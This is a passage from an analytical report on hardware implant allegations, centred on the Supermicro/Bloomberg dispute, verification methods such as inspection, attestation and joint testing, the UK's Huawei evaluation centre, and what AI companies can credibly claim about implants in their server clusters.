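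A random list of serial numbers is useless if somebody can move the numbers to other servers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend checking that the stickers haven't been tampered with and that the equipment works. They suggest using serial numbers only as a first screen, then switching a chip on and having it prove its identity cryptographically. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors name the chips they want to see at short notice, so that a cheat has little time to prepare them. These measures would make it hard to substitute a clean server for an altered one, but a server with an added chip could pass all of them, because its processors and serial numbers would be genuine.

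### After the inspectors leave

A clean result applies only to the day of the inspection. If inspectors check a board at the factory, somebody can still intercept it on the way to the customer. If they check it on arrival, a technician can still alter it during a repair.

An inspection also doesn't cover chips installed after it. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips in which about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would receive about 450 replacements a year. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) therefore calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

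Seals can keep an earlier inspection result valid for longer. The IAEA may seal a container of spent nuclear fuel to something immovable so that inspectors don't have to lift it again to examine the underside. An operator could likewise seal server cases and record who opened them. But technicians have to open servers far more often than anyone moves spent fuel, and a seal doesn't stop altered firmware that arrives over the network.

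### What a clean result does rule out

Inspections are good at detecting alterations that affect many boards. If half the boards of a model had an added chip, ten chosen at random would all be clean only about one time in a thousand. Changes to a master design are especially easy to catch, since every board made from it should have them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes for this reason that inspectors confirm an AI chip's design by examining a few randomly selected chips.

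One of Bloomberg's allegations would be easy to test this way. According to Robertson and Riley, investigators found the malicious BIOS code of 2010 in Pentagon servers that different factories had made at different times, and concluded that it was added during design. Part of the code was reportedly in an area that owners cannot easily erase or update. If ordinary customers received the same code, many surviving servers from that period should still contain it, and reading the chips of a few dozen might settle the matter. If only the Pentagon's servers had it, the test would require access to those servers.

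Nardello's inspection makes it unlikely that Supermicro was shipping large numbers of boards with visible added chips in 2018, or that its master design files included them. Supermicro deserves some credit for announcing the review before it had a result, because customers would have asked what had happened if it had buried a bad one. CyberScoop's *Supermicro concludes ‘Big Hack’ investigation, says no tampering* reports that, on the day the result came out, the NSA's Rob Joyce said he had still seen no examples of hardware tampering, which "leaves a physical trail". An attacker who alters more boards leaves more physical evidence. The inspection provides much less evidence about a small batch from 2015, or about boards altered after they left the factory.

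A precise allegation is easier to disprove. The owner of 7,000 servers who knew the board model and the chip's exact position might need only a quick look or a single X-ray of each server, and could check them all during routine maintenance. But two former senior officials told Robertson and Riley that the government had kept the technical details classified.

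## Who could settle a disputed implant claim?

A finding settles a dispute only if people who expected the opposite answer accept it. Nobody in the Supermicro dispute could have produced such a finding alone. Those who may have evidence have a stake in the answer or a duty to keep quiet, and the laboratories both sides might trust have no boards from the incidents Bloomberg described.

### Who holds what

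| Candidate | What it holds | What it could show | What keeps it quiet | Would the other side believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with old boards | Possible specimens and purchase records | Whether their own boards carry an extra part | Embarrassment; most boards from 2015 are probably gone | Not one owner, but perhaps several unconnected ones |
| Supermicro | Design files and production records | Whether a part belongs on the board | Trade secrets, sales, share price | An admission, yes; a denial, no |
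| Bloomberg and its sources | Notes; perhaps access to reports and images | What each source saw | Promises of anonymity; risk of prosecution | A retraction, yes; more anonymous sources, no |
| Forensic firms | Reports, scans, perhaps boards | What they found and how | Contracts with clients; classification | Probably, if they released their data |
| FBI and Defense Department | Case files, perhaps specimens | Whether anyone examined an altered board | Classification; the FBI's no-comment policy | A board, probably; a bare statement, less so |
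| Congressional committees | No evidence of their own, but subpoena power | Documents and sworn testimony | Other priorities; classified answers | Only if they published the evidence |
| Courts | Nothing until somebody sues | Documents and sworn testimony | No known suit about the chips; settlements; secrecy orders | Yes, if a judgment dealt with the chips |
| Independent and university laboratories | Equipment and skill | What a part is and does | No specimens, design files or funding | Yes, if both sides had accepted the laboratory |

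Supermicro and Bloomberg could each end the dispute quickly, but only by conceding. Nobody would suspect Supermicro of inventing an implant in its own products, and Supermicro would gladly accept a retraction from Bloomberg. Repeating their original positions changes few minds.

Amazon could easily publish the outside report on Elemental's security, which Amazon says found no hardware problems, and let the firm that wrote it discuss it. That would test Bloomberg's allegation at its origin. Bloomberg could say how many of its 17 sources had seen a board, a photograph or a report, though that might expose a source if very few people had access to such evidence.

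If Mike Janke's account is right, the two security companies he advised did their work after an FBI briefing, so they would probably need the government's permission and their own lawyers' approval to discuss it publicly. An ordinary customer needs no permission to X-ray a server it owns, but it may not want to tell its own clients what it found.

### What Congress tried

Members of Congress sent at least five letters in the twelve days after the first report. On 6 October 2018 the House Oversight Committee's *Letter to Department of Homeland Security, Director of National Intelligence* (2018) asked both recipients and the FBI for a briefing. Senator John Thune asked Apple, Amazon and Supermicro to brief his staff by 12 October, according to The Hill's *GOP senator wants Apple, Amazon to give briefing on reported Super Micro*.

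Senators Marco Rubio and Richard Blumenthal asked Supermicro whether it had ever found tampering with components or firmware, according to MeriTalk, a publication about government technology. Supermicro replied that it had seen no evidence of tampering with its hardware components, as Dennis (2018) reported in *Super Micro Tells Senators No Evidence of Chinese Hardware Hack*. An answer limited to hardware would not cover altered firmware.

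Three other senators wrote to President Trump with questions the government was best placed to answer. *Cortez Masto, Markey, Brown Demand Answers from Administration* (Office of Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, 2018) reproduces their letter. They asked which agencies used Supermicro boards, when the government had learned of the chips, and whether it had investigated other companies' motherboards. They wanted a reply by 2 November, but the administration is not known to have answered publicly.

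Senator Ron Johnson questioned the FBI's director at a hearing on 10 October, and the director gave the bureau's usual refusal to confirm or deny. Six days later, Johnson and Senator Claire McCaskill asked the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security for a classified briefing by 25 October. The South China Morning Post reported in *US senators demand probe into China's alleged hacking of tech giants' supply* that the agencies were still processing the request. A staff member of Thune's committee told the newspaper that the committee had no investigation scheduled.

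A classified briefing could have satisfied Johnson, but it would not have settled the claim for the public because he could not have repeated what he heard. A subpoena to Amazon for the Elemental report would have been more useful. Amazon said no government investigation was involved, so it could hardly have argued that the report was classified. No committee is known to have issued such a subpoena.

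### Records requests

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. No request about the Supermicro stories is publicly known, but an earlier case suggests how the NSA would respond to one. After a cyber attack on Google in 2010, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the NSA for its communications with Google about encryption and cyber security. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any, and an appeals court upheld that answer (Brown, 2012). According to EPIC's summary, the law governing the NSA exempts information about any of the agency's functions from disclosure.

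An agency can answer a Freedom of Information Act request by refusing to confirm or deny that records exist, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Office of Government Information Services (OGIS, 2024), which oversees the Act, explains that an agency giving this response will ordinarily not search for the records. A Glomar response about Supermicro would therefore not be evidence that a file existed. Such responses are also common. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press counted about 1,000 a year from the agencies that supplied figures. The NSA gave more than 2,700 over five years, just over half the total.

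A narrower request might be more likely to succeed. Mukul Kumar said the FBI briefing he attended in 2015 was unclassified, so a requester could ask for the slides or notes used to warn companies rather than the investigation file. The FBI could still refuse, because the Act also protects some law-enforcement records. But a municipal utility was among the organisations that told Bloomberg they had received a warning, and state laws generally give the public access to records held by public bodies. Anyone who could identify the utility could ask it for a copy of any material the FBI left with it. Such material would show what the FBI believed, and might describe the chip well enough for owners to look for it.

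### Lawsuits

In December 2018 a person familiar with Supermicro's review told Menn that the company was still considering its legal options, but it is not known to have sued Bloomberg. California, where Supermicro is based, and New York, where Bloomberg is based, normally allow one year to sue for libel, so Supermicro's time to sue over the second report had probably run out by February 2022.

Supermicro's decision not to sue is weak evidence that the story was true. A libel case would have let Bloomberg's lawyers demand the company's internal files while it was dealing with accounting problems. In November 2018 Supermicro warned investors not to rely on several years of its financial statements, and the following May it admitted extensive accounting violations. It also had reason to doubt that it would win, because a US court would probably have treated such a prominent company as a public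 figure and required it to prove that the reporters knew the story was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Bloomberg could have won by showing that Robertson and Riley honestly believed their sources, without the court having to decide whether the chips existed.

Shareholders would have struggled to show fraud, because Bloomberg had not accused Supermicro's management of knowing about the chips. The day after the first report, Robbins LLP's *Shareholder Investigation of Super Micro Comp* (2018) described the hack as fact and invited owners of Supermicro stock to contact the law firm about a possible case against the company's officers. No suit over the chips appeared among the cases that Supermicro disclosed to investors the following year.

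*Hessefort v. Super Micro Computer*, a shareholder case that lasted from 2018 to 2023, concerned accounting and did not test the chip story, though people sometimes assume it did. Investors filed it in February 2018, eight months before the first report of the alleged chips. The *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Class Action* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) states that the case covered people who bought shares between August 2016 and January 2018, and that the alleged falsehoods were about revenue recorded too early. In March 2021 the judge let much of the case proceed, according to Robbins Geller, the investors' lawyers. The parties then exchanged documents under a protective order, which restricts who may see them, and settled for $18.25 million without a trial. The court gave final approval in May 2023, according to Kessler Topaz Meltzer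 & Check's *Super Micro Computer, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*. A newer shareholder suit is about illegal exports to China, as Stempel (2026) reported in *Super Micro sued by shareholders over China-related criminal case against co-founder, others*.

The securities regulator, the SEC, came closer to the chip allegations when it subpoenaed Supermicro after the first report. The company said it was cooperating. But the SEC is not known to have published anything it learned about the chips. The settlement Supermicro (2020) announced with the agency covered the company's accounting and disclosures for fiscal years 2014 to 2017.

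### The centre that evaluated Huawei

Congress and the SEC took up the Supermicro allegations only after Bloomberg had published them. In the UK, the government and the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei set up a permanent centre for checking Huawei's equipment, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. The two sides share control of the centre, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). Huawei owns it through a subsidiary and agrees its budget. The staff need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, approves the list of products they examine.

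The head of the NCSC chairs the Oversight Board, and a senior Huawei executive is deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young check every year whether the centre can work independently of Huawei's headquarters, but they do not judge the quality of its technical work. In 2020 the centre had 39 staff and produced 30 reports, including 24 on single products and five on equipment as UK operators had deployed it.

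The board's confidence fell over time. Its *2016 Annual Report* concluded that the risks to national security from Huawei's equipment had been "sufficiently mitigated", but its *2018 Annual Report* offered "only limited assurance" that they could be sufficiently mitigated in the long term. The board used similar words in 2019, when it blamed the faults on poor engineering and not on interference by the Chinese state, as Li and Soo reported in the *South China Morning Post*. It again offered only limited assurance in 2020, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *UK's cyber centre says Huawei fails to address vulnerabilities*. The 2021 report found no overall improvement in Huawei's engineering quality, although the company had fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported during the year.

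"Limited assurance" is an honest verdict, and nobody offered a similar one in the Supermicro dispute. It was also hard for Huawei to dismiss, because the board's members, including a Huawei executive, unanimously agreed on the 2021 report and published it without a confidential annex.

The centre was much better suited to finding flaws in a product than implants in particular units. It requested hardware from Huawei, and a manufacturer that wanted to hide an implant could have sent clean equipment. In 2020 the hardware for six of the nine requests arrived late. The board accepted this because the delays had not affected the centre's work. Accepting delays is reasonable when every unit has the same flaw, but in a search for implants, a delay would give someone time to swap the equipment.

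The centre had a similar problem with software. Its staff could read Huawei's source code, but this was useful only if the same code was running in British networks. The NCSC therefore wanted Huawei to show "binary equivalence", a match between the code the centre inspected and the product operators installed. Huawei did so for eight product builds in 2020, ten years after the centre opened. Matching an inspected circuit board to the boards in use would be harder, because nobody can compare two boards as exactly as two files.

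Outside events also limited the centre's independence. US sanctions on Huawei disrupted its work, and in November 2020 it had to move into a new company to keep operating. A contractual matter that year restricted in practice which products the NCSC could choose for evaluation. In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei equipment. It cited new US rules that could make it impossible to give enough assurance about some products, and did not cite an implant.

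Other schemes check less. The *Network Equipment Security Assurance Summary Audit Report* (2025) from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, records that the security firm atsec audited Huawei's product development process. *Certification Report Huawei iMaster MAE V100R024C10SPC210* (Kvassnes, 2025) certifies a network-management product that a Dutch laboratory evaluated, with Huawei as both developer and sponsor. A buyer can learn from such documents whether a manufacturer follows sound procedures, but they are little help in deciding whether somebody altered a particular shipment.

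### A body to say who did it

The Huawei centre looked for weaknesses and had no general mandate to identify attackers. In 2017, *Stateless Attribution*, a Microsoft-sponsored study by the research organisation RAND, proposed an international consortium to identify them. Experts from universities, companies and research groups would investigate major cyber attacks and publish their evidence and reasoning for others to check. Governments would not be members, because other countries would suspect them of blaming their enemies or protecting their friends.

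Such a consortium would address one weakness in the Supermicro dispute, since China would never accept an FBI finding that the Chinese military was responsible. But it would depend on victims to invite it in and share their data. Apple and Amazon say they were not victims, so they would have had no reason to invite it. The consortium would also lack the secret intelligence on which Bloomberg's account of Chinese responsibility rests, so although it could assess an altered board, it would probably have to rely on a government to determine who ordered the alteration.

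### A joint test

A joint test could answer the narrower question of whether surviving boards have added chips. Bloomberg and Supermicro would each choose a laboratory, and they would agree on a coordinator, perhaps a university with no ties to either.

The parties to the dispute would first write down a claim specific enough to test, such as "Some boards of these models, made between 2013 and 2015, carry a part that is not in the design and can control the BMC", rather than "Chinese spies hacked Supermicro". They would also agree beforehand on the methods, on what would count as a detection, and on what each of them would publicly accept if it lost. Otherwise the loser could object to the methods afterwards.

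The coordinator would then collect boards from many unconnected owners, including resellers and anyone with unopened spares. The rarer the implants were alleged to be, the more boards the coordinator would need. Servers that Elemental sold to other customers before Amazon bought the company would be especially useful, because Bloomberg's account of the chips starts with Elemental. Supermicro could provide a reference board and the design files, but not the boards to be tested.

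In sport, officials divide an athlete's urine between two sealed bottles so that a second test can check the first. A circuit board can't be divided this way, so the coordinator could instead photograph and scan each board with both sides watching, seal it, and send boards from the same batch to two laboratories. Each laboratory would run the tests that do no damage, then exchange boards with the other and repeat the tests. Nobody would grind down a board or open a part until both laboratories had finished these tests.

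The coordinator should include some decoy boards with working implants, so that the test also measures how well the laboratories find them. If a laboratory found all 20 of 20 hidden implants, its true miss rate for implants of that kind would probably be below 14 percent, using the same 95 percent standard as for a clean sample. If it found only 12, a clean result on the other boards would mean much less. Some decoys should have implants buried between the board's layers, because otherwise the test would not measure whether the laboratories can find those.

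Each laboratory would send its results to the coordinator before seeing the other's, and the coordinator would publish both sets on a date fixed in advance, whatever they were. If the laboratories disagreed about a board, they would jointly choose a third to examine it. A confirmed implant would prove that someone had tampered with that board, and investigators could then trace the board's history. Finding no implants would mainly weaken the version of the allegation in which thousands of servers were altered.

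Neither side has much reason to volunteer now, but the coordinator could start without them, using second-hand boards, and leave a place open for each side's laboratory. A company that declined the invitation would find it harder to complain about the result.

### Cost, secrecy and trade secrets

Putting every board through every examination in a joint test would be expensive, so the laboratories could photograph and X-ray all the boards and reserve the slower work for those with unexplained parts, plus a few chosen at random. The cost should also be weighed against the damage from an unresolved accusation. Supermicro lost roughly $430 million in market value on the day of the first report. Both sides could pay into a fund before testing began, so that neither could withhold money after seeing an early result.

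Secrecy is a more serious objection, because governments may hold the only altered boards. The Huawei centre partly answers this, since its staff were cleared to handle secret material and its oversight board still published its conclusions. The US government could similarly let cleared laboratory staff examine a circuit board and publish what the suspect part did, without revealing how investigators had found it. That would work only if the government wanted the matter settled. Trammell Hudson and Monta Elkins have already shown in public how to build such devices, which weakens any objection from officials that publication would teach other attackers.

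Supermicro could object that its designs are trade secrets, as it told customers in October 2018, according to MeriTalk. But Huawei let outsiders with security clearance read its source code, and Supermicro itself agreed to a protective order for confidential documents in the *Hessefort* case. The coordinator could hold the design files under similar terms and publish only the differences between them and a board. Often the laboratories would only need to ask whether an unexplained part belonged on the board, and Supermicro could answer with one line from the parts list of a board that is now more than ten years old.

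## What can an AI company credibly say about implants in its clusters?

An AI company can credibly describe how it checked its servers and what it found, but it cannot credibly promise that they contain no implants. None of the companies discussed below has made that promise about a whole AI cluster, the large group of linked servers that trains or runs AI models. Their published material ranges from blanket denials to audited inspection procedures, and some of it is much more informative than the rest.

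### Why a cluster is worth attacking

Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine what the model can do. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it. Every server that runs a model keeps at least part of its weights in memory, and on many boards the BMC can read that memory. An intruder who controlled a BMC through an added chip or altered firmware might therefore be able to read those weights.

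Getting a large model's weights out would be harder, because they can fill hundreds of gigabytes and a transfer of that size is much easier to notice than a short message to an outside computer. An implant might be more useful for stealing passwords and keys to other machines, or for sabotage, since a few servers failing at the right moment could delay a training run.

Companies are also building clusters very quickly. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, reports that US operators' spending on physical assets grew by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024. It describes the new data centres as "not on track to be secure against advanced nation-state threats" and predicts that many will be outside the West, where they will be especially vulnerable.

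### The Gladstone report

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. Harris and Harris (2025) warned in *America's Superintelligence Project* that Chinese-made parts in American AI data centres could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage. They spent a year on the work and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals, and researchers and executives at leading AI companies. In November 2024 they toured a data centre that housed AI clusters, and a team of former operators who came with them looked for ways to attack it.

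Their section on hardware emphasizes BMCs, which they call a "soft underbelly" of AI servers. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70 percent of the world's BMC chips, and Harris and Harris write that its chips are in every Nvidia DGX, a ready-made AI server. They expect Chinese intelligence to be targeting ASPEED already. The concern is reasonable because an attacker who got inside one such supplier could reach many companies' clusters. But it is a forecast, and the readable text of the section gives no example of anyone finding an altered BMC or an added chip in an AI server.

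Readers cannot check much of the detail. Most interviewees are anonymous, and Harris and Harris replaced many passages with asterisks, including parts of their account of what an intruder could do with a BMC. A footnote credits that account to private communication with one named person, Seth Demsey. Harris and Harris also write that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed" in Chinese-made electrical transformers, which supply data centres with power. Their link for this claim appears to lead to a news story from the broadcaster CBN.

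The replies did little to settle the matter. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo's article in *TIME*, reports that the White House did not respond. OpenAI said it was not clear what the claims referred to, that they "appear outdated", and that a committee of its board oversaw a rigorous security programme. Its complaint about clarity was fair, because nobody can rebut a redacted allegation in detail. But its reply came after claims about the theft of weights from AI companies, and it did not mention hardware. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, agreed that American AI companies were poorly matched against Chinese intelligence, and noted that criminal gangs had already broken into Nvidia.

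Harris and Harris also told Perrigo about two incidents that officials and data-centre operators had described to them. In one, somebody stole intellectual property from a leading US company's AI data centre. In the other, an attack on an unnamed component failed. Neither account identifies the company or mentions an implant. Both are secondhand, like most of the testimony about Supermicro.

The warning became firmer as others repeated it. Harris and Harris wrote that Chinese components in electrical substations "can be used" as back doors. War on the Rocks (2025), a national security publication, listed "Chinese parts providing back-door access" among the vulnerabilities Harris and Harris had documented, and cited their "extraordinary inside access" as a reason to believe them. That access makes the warning more credible, but it doesn't show that anyone has tampered with the parts.

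A former intelligence official, speaking about the security of programmes that develop weapons of mass destruction, told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence was to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the last component. No AI company could meet that standard. Harris and Harris accept that perfect security is impossible. They think screening hardware on arrival helps but is inadequate against an attacker who controls major parts of the supply chain. An AI company that buys servers on the open market can therefore only say how much checking it has done.

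### What attestation proves

Cloud companies, which own many of the servers that AI developers rent, publish descriptions of their procedures. Microsoft, for example, says it works with the makers of Azure's components and servers to meet its security requirements in areas such as the secure start-up, recovery and updating of firmware. Such commitments are useful, but they describe how suppliers should work, not the condition of any particular server.

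Attestation comes closer to evidence about a particular server. It is a signed report from a device about its identity and the firmware it is running.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of each piece of firmware before that firmware runs, and stores the fingerprints where later software cannot rewrite them.
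3. Somebody who wants to check the server sends it a random number.
4. The chip signs the random number together with the fingerprints. Because the number is new each time, an intruder cannot replay an old report.
5. The checker verifies the signature and the certificate, then compares the fingerprints with a list of approved firmware.

If everything matches, the response came from a genuine chip that recorded only approved firmware. This is strong evidence against most altered firmware, but weaker evidence against a tainted update, because an intruder inside the supplier's systems might get the malicious version onto the approved list.

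Attestation can miss an added chip entirely, because the report covers only the parts that the designers built into the process. A board with an extra chip can therefore produce the same report as a board without one. Trammell Hudson's demonstration implant changed data on its way from the flash chip to the BMC. If the trusted chip fingerprints exactly what the BMC goes on to run, the fingerprint will be wrong and attestation will catch the change. It will miss the implant if the trusted chip reads the flash chip by a different route, or if the implant waits until the measurement is over. An implant that imitates an administrator at the console might never touch the firmware. A clean attestation is equally likely whether or not implants that evade it in these ways are present, a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's belief about them.

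The US standards agency NIST has published a way to extend the check to a computer's other components. The manufacturer stores information about the genuine parts inside the device, and the buyer validates it with software tools. This should detect a swapped memory module or disk. It would probably miss a chip that never identifies itself to the computer, since neither the manufacturer's list nor the buyer's would include it.

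Another technology, confidential computing, could make an implant less useful even if nobody finds it. It isolates a computation in a protected part of the processor and memory so that the cloud company's software cannot read the data. A BMC that copied the protected memory should get only encrypted data. But ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, explains that the customer must still trust the hardware underneath. The customer may also have to trust the hardware's makers to check their own products. For example, when the security firm CENSUS examined confidential computing on a Google Cloud server with an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs, it validated the reports with services that Intel and Nvidia run.

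The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs, says in a document on secure start-up that cloud companies cannot rely on "procurement agreements or attestation alone". It wants protection to cover every stage from design and manufacturing to shipping, installation and operation.

### China's allegation against Nvidia

An attestation that depends on the chip maker's keys is of little use to a customer who suspects the maker. China raised that suspicion in the summer of 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. Chinese state media demanded that the company prove its chips were secure. Like the rigging of Crypto AG's encryption machines, a backdoor that Nvidia designed into its own chip would not strictly be an implant, but a customer would find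 it just as hard to detect.

Nvidia replied in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official. Reber also argued against proposals to make such controls compulsory, and acknowledged that some people suspected they already existed. The proposals gave the Chinese authorities a plausible reason to worry, but they are not evidence that Nvidia's GPUs already contain a kill switch.

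Nvidia knows its designs better than anyone else, so Reber was in a good position to know whether they included a backdoor. But his denial is weak evidence, because Nvidia would have lost customers everywhere if it had admitted to a backdoor, and it would almost certainly have denied one whether or not it existed. The denial also covers less than a cluster's owner may assume, because Reber was describing Nvidia's GPUs and could not vouch for a card altered in transit or a server board built by another company.

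The word "backdoor" needs a definition too. A commenter under Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, pointed to Absolute Persistence, a security product. Its maker says it is in the firmware of more than 600 million devices and survives a reinstalled operating system, a new hard drive and a firmware update. An owner who had never heard of the product might call it a backdoor. An AI company that denies having "backdoors" should therefore specify what it looked for, such as parts that aren't in the design or any undocumented means of remote control.

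Probably no proof would have satisfied Beijing. Nvidia could have let a laboratory compare a few randomly chosen chips with the design files and read the firmware, much as Huawei let security-cleared staff at its British evaluation centre read its source code. That might have ruled out a crude kill switch, but a deliberate weakness that looked like an ordinary mistake could still have passed the examination. Nvidia would also have had to show its most valuable designs to people Beijing trusted.

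The Chinese regulator is not known to have published a technical finding, and Nvidia is not known to have supplied the proof that state media wanted. Trade policy makes China's later behaviour hard to interpret. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that Chinese policy was apparently to promote domestic suppliers even if this caused short-term shortages, and that the government might also fear depending on foreign technology that could be cut off. Chinese companies could therefore avoid an American chip even if their engineers had found nothing in it.

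### What a supplier's leaders know

An AI company might ask its server maker for a written assurance, but the US export case against Supermicro's co-founder Wally Liaw and two others shows how little it could cover. The case concerns the alleged smuggling of AI servers to China, not implants, and prosecutors did not charge the company. Liaw denies the charges, and one of the other defendants, a sales manager in Taiwan, has not appeared in court, according to Constantin.

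Supermicro gave confident public assurances that it complied with export rules during the period when, prosecutors say, its servers were being diverted to China. *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), filed on behalf of shareholders by the City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System, a Florida pension fund, collects these assurances. In April 2024 a law firm told Reuters on Supermicro's behalf that the company "goes above and beyond what U.S. export restrictions require". That December Supermicro told reporters that it followed all the export rules for Nvidia chips. It also published a policy saying the same. The Justice Department alleges that in 2024 and 2025 the defendants directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro's servers and diverted massive quantities of them to China.

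The pension fund alleges that Supermicro's leaders knew their statements were false. The company's chief executive, Charles Liang, gave the opposite account in an open letter in March, which described Supermicro as a victim of schemes that had "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team" (Supermicro, 2026). The claim about the compliance team fits prosecutors' allegation that the defendants set up the replica servers to fool it. If Liang is right, staff who assured the public that the company obeyed the rules could have been honestly mistaken.

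Internal investigations did not solve the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2024 a board member, Susie Giordano, reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade the controls. Even if she had chosen the 11 at random and could always recognise a bad one, finding none would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that no more than about 24 percent of all transactions were bad. The review may also have come too early to catch most of the alleged scheme.

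In a larger investigation that finished in August 2026, an outside law firm and forensic accountants examined the transactions in the indictment and some with other customers. Supermicro announced that they had found no evidence that "any current member of senior management" knew of the alleged diversion. The word "current" excludes Liaw, a former director and senior vice president, so the statement would be true even if he had known everything. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation* reports that the company dismissed several staff after the inquiry. Taiwanese prosecutors were meanwhile pursuing a related case, in which a court had ordered the detention of two other Supermicro employees (Stanciuc, 2026, *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe*).

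Supermicro's leaders could have discovered the alleged diversion more easily than they could discover an implant. The servers were large, expensive and individually numbered, and their sale left invoices and shipping records. If a bribed engineer at a subcontractor added a chip to a few boards, head office might have no record of it. A supplier could therefore sincerely say it knows of no tampering even if someone had altered its products.

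### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has published an unusually detailed account of how it guards against hardware tampering in Private Cloud Compute, its system for processing AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple built the system to protect users' data more than model weights, but an implant would threaten both.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company inventories and takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacturing, then seals the server and activates a tamper sensor. When the server reaches a data centre, several Apple teams check it again and compare data from independent sources, while an outside observer watches. A server that passes receives a cryptographic certificate, and users' devices will not send data to a server without one.

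This procedure avoids several of the weaknesses in Supermicro's 2018 audit. It covers every server rather than a sample, and it includes a physical examination as well as attestation. Because the certificate is tied to a key inside the server's processor, moving a serial-number sticker to another server would not be enough to pass. How well the procedure would detect a buried chip depends on whether the images show the board's inner layers and on what Apple compares them with.

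In an outside audit of these controls, EY (2026) examined how Apple admitted servers to the system during the year ending in April 2026. It concluded that the controls were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" that Apple met its commitments, which include maintaining a chain of custody and confirming that the processors are genuine and untampered. Staff from three separate Apple teams must take part before any certificate is issued, and each server has to pass five checks. But the auditors tested whether Apple followed its procedure effectively, and did not report inspecting any circuit boards for implants.

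According to Apple's description in the audit report, one purpose of the procedure is to confirm that each server arrives exactly as it left the factory. That is a good defence against interdiction, but it would do nothing against seeding, because a server implanted at the factory would arrive unchanged. Only the earlier inventory and imaging could catch such an implant.

The audit also has limits that matter if the attacker is a foreign state. EY did not examine the three companies that provide physical security at some of the data centres. The report lists "persistent attackers with the resources to use advanced technical means" among the things that can defeat any such controls, and that description fits an intelligence agency. A notice at the front limits reliance on the report to Apple, certain security researchers and business customers.

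Apple does not claim that its checks will catch everything. It assumes that a sophisticated attacker might get physical access to a server, defeat some of its protections, and perhaps extract data during processing. It therefore tries to make any single altered server less useful to them. Requests pass through an outside company's relay that hides the user's IP address, and each device encrypts its request for only a small group of servers. Someone who controlled one server could read a small share of the traffic but could not choose which users' requests to read.

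That protects users much better than it would protect model weights. An attacker who wants one person's messages has to reach a particular request, but one who wants the weights may be able to take them from any server that holds them. To protect weights, an AI developer would need other measures, such as strict limits on how much data can leave the cluster.

In June 2026 Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres, where the servers contain Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and a Google security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the hardware involved. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, attestation relies on at least two sources of trust from independent vendors, so an attacker would have to defeat both. These measures make it difficult to slip an unlisted server into the system or to exploit one vendor's stolen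 key, but they do not show that a listed server has no extra chip. Apple also said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

### Ranking the possible statements

The table runs from the statement that gives an outsider the least reason for confidence to the one that gives the most.

| Statement | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Our clusters are clean" | An examination of every board and chip that could not miss an implant, with no changes since | Nothing, if true, but no company could show it to be true |
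| "Our suppliers assure us that there are no implants" | The suppliers' records and an account of their checks | Anything their leaders don't know, and anything that happened after shipping |
| "We have found no implants" | A description of what the company looked for, where and how | Everything the company did not look for |
| "Every server passes attestation" | Signed reports and the list of approved firmware | Added chips, and malicious firmware on the approved list |
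| "We image every server before use while an outsider watches" | The written procedure, the observer's account and a test with planted implants | Parts the images cannot show, and later repairs |
| "An outside laboratory inspected n randomly chosen servers by method M on date D and found none" | A record of the random selection, the laboratory's report and its measured miss rate | A small number of implants, those the method misses, and changes since D |

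"Our clusters are clean" is the least valuable statement because a company could not support it and might make it anyway. "We have found no implants" can be worth more in a dispute than its rank suggests, because it can directly contradict a specific allegation, as Apple's denial did in 2018. Without such an allegation, it gives little reassurance, because a company that had never opened a server could say it too.

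Only the last statement lets a reader calculate anything. Suppose a laboratory finds all 20 test implants, so it probably misses fewer than 14 percent of that kind, and then inspects 600 of a cluster's 12,500 servers. If it finds no implants, that is good evidence that no more than about 70 servers in the cluster contain one of that kind. This claim is definite enough for a later discovery to prove it wrong, though it would not reassure a company that feared a single altered server.

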